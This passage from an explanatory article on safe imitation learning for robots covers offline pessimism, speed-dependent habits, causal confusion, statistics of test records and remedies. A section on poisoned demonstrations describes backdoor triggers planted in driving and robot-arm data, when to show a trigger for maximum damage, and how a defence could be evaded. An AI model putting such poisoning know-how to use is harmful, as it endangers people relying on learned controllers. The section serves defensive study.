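where $\hat Q$ is the estimated total cost, $u$ measures how poorly the data support the action, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another way is to consider only actions that resemble the recorded ones, as Gelo and colleagues do with a neural network that has learned to generate such actions.

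The grid shows the limits of this approach. Suppose the learner's model correctly predicts where each move leads but omits the laptop, and its only recording is the eight-move demonstration. The learner adds $\lambda$ to the cost of every move that isn't in the demonstration. The straight route has four such moves, so its penalised cost is $4+4\lambda$. The safe six-move route along row 1 also has four, so it costs $6+4\lambda$. The demonstrated route costs 8. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot drives over the laptop, and if it is above 1, the robot repeats the demonstration. No value of $\lambda$ makes it take the safe six-move route, because the penalty is the same for untried moves whether they are safe or dangerous.

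Pessimism can also preserve a demonstrator's dangerous habits. If 90 of 100 unlabelled recordings go straight over the laptop, the data support that route best. Gelo and colleagues warn that offline learners inherit the safety profile of whoever produced the data.

The opposite problem arises when most of the data are unsafe. Suppose every recorded run goes straight towards the laptop and a supervisor stops it there. A learner that treats all unrecorded moves as unsafe then has no acceptable way to reach the goal, so its best option is to stay at (0,0). Gelo and colleagues list this excessive caution as a risk of their method. They found that RCI reduced violations whether the recordings came from controllers trained for the task, from random actions or from a mixture, but they did not measure how much safe data a learner needs to complete its task.

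Pessimism is still a sensible default where a new trial could injure someone. A robot that refuses to move or repeats a slow route is usually easier to deal with than one that tries something nobody has recorded. This advantage disappears if the recorded behaviour is itself dangerous.

### Habits that depend on the demonstrator's conditions

A driving habit that is safe at one speed can be dangerous at another. Suppose a driver travelling at 10 metres per second always starts braking 15 metres before an obstacle. If the car decelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, so the habit is safe. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres, so a controller trained to imitate the driver will crash if it still starts braking at 15 metres.

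Robot arms have a subtler version of this problem. An arm lags slightly behind its commands, and an operator may compensate by aiming a little past the target. A cloned controller copies those commands, but the lag changes when the arm moves faster. In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) sped up a cloned controller in simulation without retraining it. Its success rate fell from 97% to 87% at moving a can and from 83% to 55% at fitting a nut onto a square peg. At high speed, the robot could also throw the can out of the workspace.

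Their system, SAIL, trains the clone to predict the positions that the arm actually reached, and uses a more accurate low-level controller to follow them. It also slows down when the gripper opens or closes, or when the motion is complicated. This raised the success rates to 92% and 86%, but the nut task then ran only about 1.2 times as fast as the demonstrations, so much of the remedy there was slowing down again. On seven physical tasks with ten attempts each, SAIL succeeded 48 times out of 70, compared with 34 for the simple speed-up. It did worse at wiping a board, possibly because its stiffer control worked poorly during sustained contact.

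Demonstrations recorded at high speed may not make a controller reliable at that speed. In the parcel experiment, the expert and the clone both succeeded in all 100 runs at normal speed. At double speed, which the demonstrations included, the expert succeeded in 84 and the clone in 53. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 297 raised the clone's success rate from 27% to 100% at normal speed, but only from 46% to 53% at double speed. A limit on joint speed wouldn't have detected the problem, because the arm's fastest joint typically reached only about 11% of its maximum speed. Most of the clone's failures were misaligned insertions, but Enwerem and colleagues could not determine what caused them.

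Other conditions can matter as much as speed. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) taught a physical robot to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two-thirds of the demonstrations, the bin was slid into place, and in the rest it was picked up and placed. The policy trained to imitate them always slid the bin. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the robot could not see, and every attempt failed.

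Their method, CUPID, looks for the demonstrations responsible for such failures. It estimates the influence of a demonstration $\xi$ on success as

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is +1 if the controller's run $\tau$ succeeds and −1 if it fails. The term $\psi$ estimates how much giving more weight to the demonstrated step $(s,a)$ would increase the log-probability of the action $a'$ that the controller took in state $s'$. A demonstration therefore gets a low score if it encourages actions that the controller takes in failed runs. The user removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrains the controller.

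After this process, the robot used the pick-and-place method more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. But CUPID first needed 25 test runs with the original controller, all of which failed. Those failures are acceptable when the robot is moving a recycling bin, but would not be in surgery.

### Cues that accompany good actions without causing them

A clone can also learn the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. Such a clone predicts the recorded driver's actions almost perfectly, but on the road it never brakes for a pedestrian, because the light doesn't come on until the car is already braking.

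*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) expresses the requirement that this clone violates as

$$P(a\mid u,v)=P(a\mid u),$$

where $u$ is the real reason for the action $a$, such as a pedestrian, and $v$ is a cue that happens to accompany it, such as the light. Once the controller knows $u$, changing $v$ should make no difference.

Testing on more recordings from the same driver does not reveal the problem, because the light accompanies braking in those recordings too. Such testing can even make the worse controller look better. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared two driving clones, one of which could also see the car's recent path. That clone predicted the actions in unseen recordings more accurately, but it had nearly twice as many collisions when it drove (an average of 6.49 compared with 3.38, with wide variation). A clone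 that can see the past may learn to repeat its previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Drivers usually continue what they were doing a moment ago, but a car that learns only to do this will never pull away after stopping at a red light.

Learned rewards can also rely on misleading cues. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which this happened with rewards learned from comparisons between runs, even when there were many comparisons.

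De Haan and colleagues train a single network while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it can act as a separate controller for each subset. To find out which inputs matter, the algorithm either runs some of these controllers and compares their total rewards, or asks an expert what to do in states where they disagree. In two simple simulated tasks, running the controllers identified the right inputs within tens of runs. Expert queries also worked and needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. On Atari games, expert queries were ineffective. Running the controllers worked better, but doing so in a real car would mean letting it be driven by the controller that waits for the brake light before braking.

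Each added input doubles the number of possible subsets of inputs. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) encodes camera images as 153,600 numbers, too many to test every subset, so its method learns which inputs to use while it trains the controller. *GABRIL* (2025) guides the cloned controller with recordings of where a human was looking. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) identifies misleading inputs by varying the starting state of the demonstrations, and needs neither further expert answers nor a known reward. This may be the most practical option when an organisation can still record new demonstrations but can't safely test a bad controller.

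CUPID can help with misleading cues as well. Agia and colleagues trained a robot to pull a book off a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually took place against a white background. Against that background, the clone often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the top book fell. The clone succeeded in 44% of attempts. After CUPID removed many of the demonstrations that linked white backgrounds to horizontal pulls, success rose to 84%. A competing method, which compared states from failed and successful runs, apparently attributed failures to the book on top instead of the background.

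### Poisoned demonstrations

An attacker can deliberately create a misleading cue, or *trigger*. Unlike random labelling errors, which tend to make performance visibly worse, this kind of *backdoor* has no obvious effect until the trigger appears.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, added a red 3 × 3 pixel square to images in a simulated driving data set. They altered 2.31% of the data, choosing only images in which the demonstrator was accelerating, and left the recorded actions unchanged, so a reviewer checking the actions would find nothing wrong. When the square was present, a policy cloned from this data accelerated 96% of the time, compared with 31% for one cloned from clean data. Without the square, the two policies earned almost the same reward, 839 and 841.

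The damage depended heavily on timing. When the attacker showed the square at 100 random moments in a run, the average reward fell only from 833 to 795. When the attacker chose moments at which the clone had high confidence in an action other than accelerating, such as turning, the reward fell to −4,732.

The same kind of attack works on physical robots. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the data, so that an arm would drop an item when an ordinary workshop object was in view. Across two industrial arms and two tasks, the controllers succeeded in 37 of 40 runs without the object in view, and the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs with it.

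A filter that enforces limits on position, speed and force would allow these actions, because dropping a screw breaks none of them. Further training on clean demonstrations didn't help either. After training with each of three amounts of extra data, the robot completed none of its five runs when the trigger was present.

The researchers' own defence worked better. It removes suspicious regions from the part of the image that the task doesn't need before the image reaches the controller. The robot then completed all five runs, although the published results also include one successful attack with the defence on. The defence relies on the trigger being in the background, so an attacker could try to defeat it by putting the trigger on the workpiece.

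### What a clean safety record proves

All five runs with the defence succeeded, but five successes are weak evidence. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. The 95% lower limit on the success rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}.$$

If five out of five trials succeed, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the success rate is only 55%. For 20 out of 20, as in the knot-tying trials, it is about 86%. For larger $n$, if all $n$ trials succeed, the corresponding upper limit on the failure rate is approximately $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3.

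Showing that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. For the parcel task, where a run lasts 14 seconds at normal speed, this would take nearly 12 hours. Showing that fewer than one in a million fails would take 16 months. A single failure in $n$ runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$.

Enwerem and colleagues apply a similar calculation to a robot's grips. Some grips lacked *force closure*, meaning the fingers could not resist pushes on the parcel from every direction. None of the 414 runs that began with such a grip succeeded. Using a slightly different formula, the researchers put the success rate for these grips at no more than 0.9%. A robot could therefore release such a grip and try again before moving the parcel.

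These limits apply only to the conditions tested. The clone's 100 successes at normal speed give a lower limit of 97% on its success rate at that speed, but it succeeded only 53% of the time at double speed. Similarly, no number of tests without the red square would have revealed the backdoor in the driving controller.

The limits also apply only to the controller tested. Enwerem and colleagues trained three clones on the same demonstrations, changing only the random numbers used to start training. At normal speed, the clones succeeded in 100%, 70% and 62% of runs. A user who retrains a controller after a successful test therefore has to test it again.

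The test also has to check every run for breaches, because a record of completed deliveries is not a safety record.

### Average cost and the safety of a single run

Even an accurate count of breaches may not be enough, because breaches differ in severity. Suppose one controller has a 1% chance per run of a breach with a safety cost of 10, and another has a 10% chance of a breach with a cost of 1. Their expected costs are the same:

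$$0.01\times 10=0.10\times 1=0.1.$$

Both satisfy a CMDP budget of 0.1, but most people would not consider them equally safe if the cost of 1 is a scratched table and the cost of 10 is a broken wrist.

The rare, severe breach is also harder to detect. In 20 test runs, the first controller has an 82% chance of showing no breaches, compared with 12% for the second.

A chance constraint that allows breaches in at most 5% of runs would accept the first controller and reject the second, while a cap of 5 on the safety cost of any single run would do the opposite. Someone who cares about both the frequency and severity of breaches therefore needs to limit both. The chance constraint in SAVED limits only frequency, because Thananjeyan and colleagues ask the user only whether each state is allowed.

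Stop feedback can make the comparison misleading. The supervisor's label is 1 for either kind of breach, so the controller that breaks wrists has an average cost of 0.01, against 0.1 for the other, and appears ten times safer. Gelo and colleagues suggest future research on feedback that records severity.

### What each remedy requires

The main protections differ in what the user has to provide.

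| Remedy | What the user needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the controller's own runs | Trials that may fail, and a reviewer who recognises a breach | Dangers that never occur in the labelled runs |
| Human intervention | An attentive person who can react in time | Sudden breaches, and anything that happens after the person leaves |
| Runtime safety filter | A stated limit or examples of danger, sensors that detect the hazard, and usually a model of the dynamics | Harmful actions that stay within the limits |
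| Verified model | A proven bound on the model's error wherever the robot will work | Constraints that nobody stated, and conditions outside the bound |

Labeling the controller's own runs is the broadest remedy because it can reveal missing states, unsuitable habits and misleading cues, but it doesn't guarantee a good controller. On the parcel task, a clone trained with DAgger, which uses this kind of feedback, succeeded in only 1% to 3% of runs at normal speed and above. The labels also arrive after the controller has acted, so this remedy suits simulators and tasks where failure does little harm.

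Early trials on a real machine are safer when a person can intervene. Someone can stop a slow arm that is about to squeeze a cup, but not one that throws a can too fast for anyone to react.

Runtime filters work best when the danger is physical and easy to state. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between filters that use a model to keep the robot within known limits and monitors that detect unusual patterns in a network's internal representation of what the robot sees. Both can miss cases where a familiar-looking object triggers a movement that looks ordinary but is wrong.

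A verified model offers the strongest protection because it can rule out a breach before the robot moves, but it is the hardest to obtain. Engineers may be able to bound the model's error for a cart on a flat floor, though doing so is much harder for a hand squeezing soft tissue.

It makes sense to combine these protections for a machine that could hurt someone. A filter can enforce the limits engineers know how to write down, and supervised trials can help them find the ones they forgot. The filter needs its own tests because it may rely on the same faulty camera as the controller.

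### Why use suboptimal data

Throwing away every imperfect demonstration would not remove all these risks, because many of the failures above came from good demonstrations. The parcel clone learned only from successes, and the driver who turned on the brake light was driving correctly.

Removing demonstrations that look poor can also remove the ones that make a controller reliable. In the recycling-bin task, two methods that favoured consistent demonstrations gave low scores to many pick-and-place runs because these runs varied more. The resulting controllers went back to sliding the bin and failed.

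How much data to discard depends on the task. When Agia and colleagues trained simulated robots on demonstrations of mixed quality, about 15% of the data was enough for lifting an object, but removing almost any demonstration made the controller worse at fitting a nut onto a square peg. Judging a demonstration by its effect on the controller is therefore safer than judging it by how skilful it looks, if the user can carry out the necessary test runs.

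Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that high-performing demonstrations can be hard to provide, while a rough one saves the user from designing a dense cost.

Unsafe recordings are also useful if someone labels them correctly. If a robot has already driven over a laptop, other robots can learn from the recording to avoid laptops without breaking another one.
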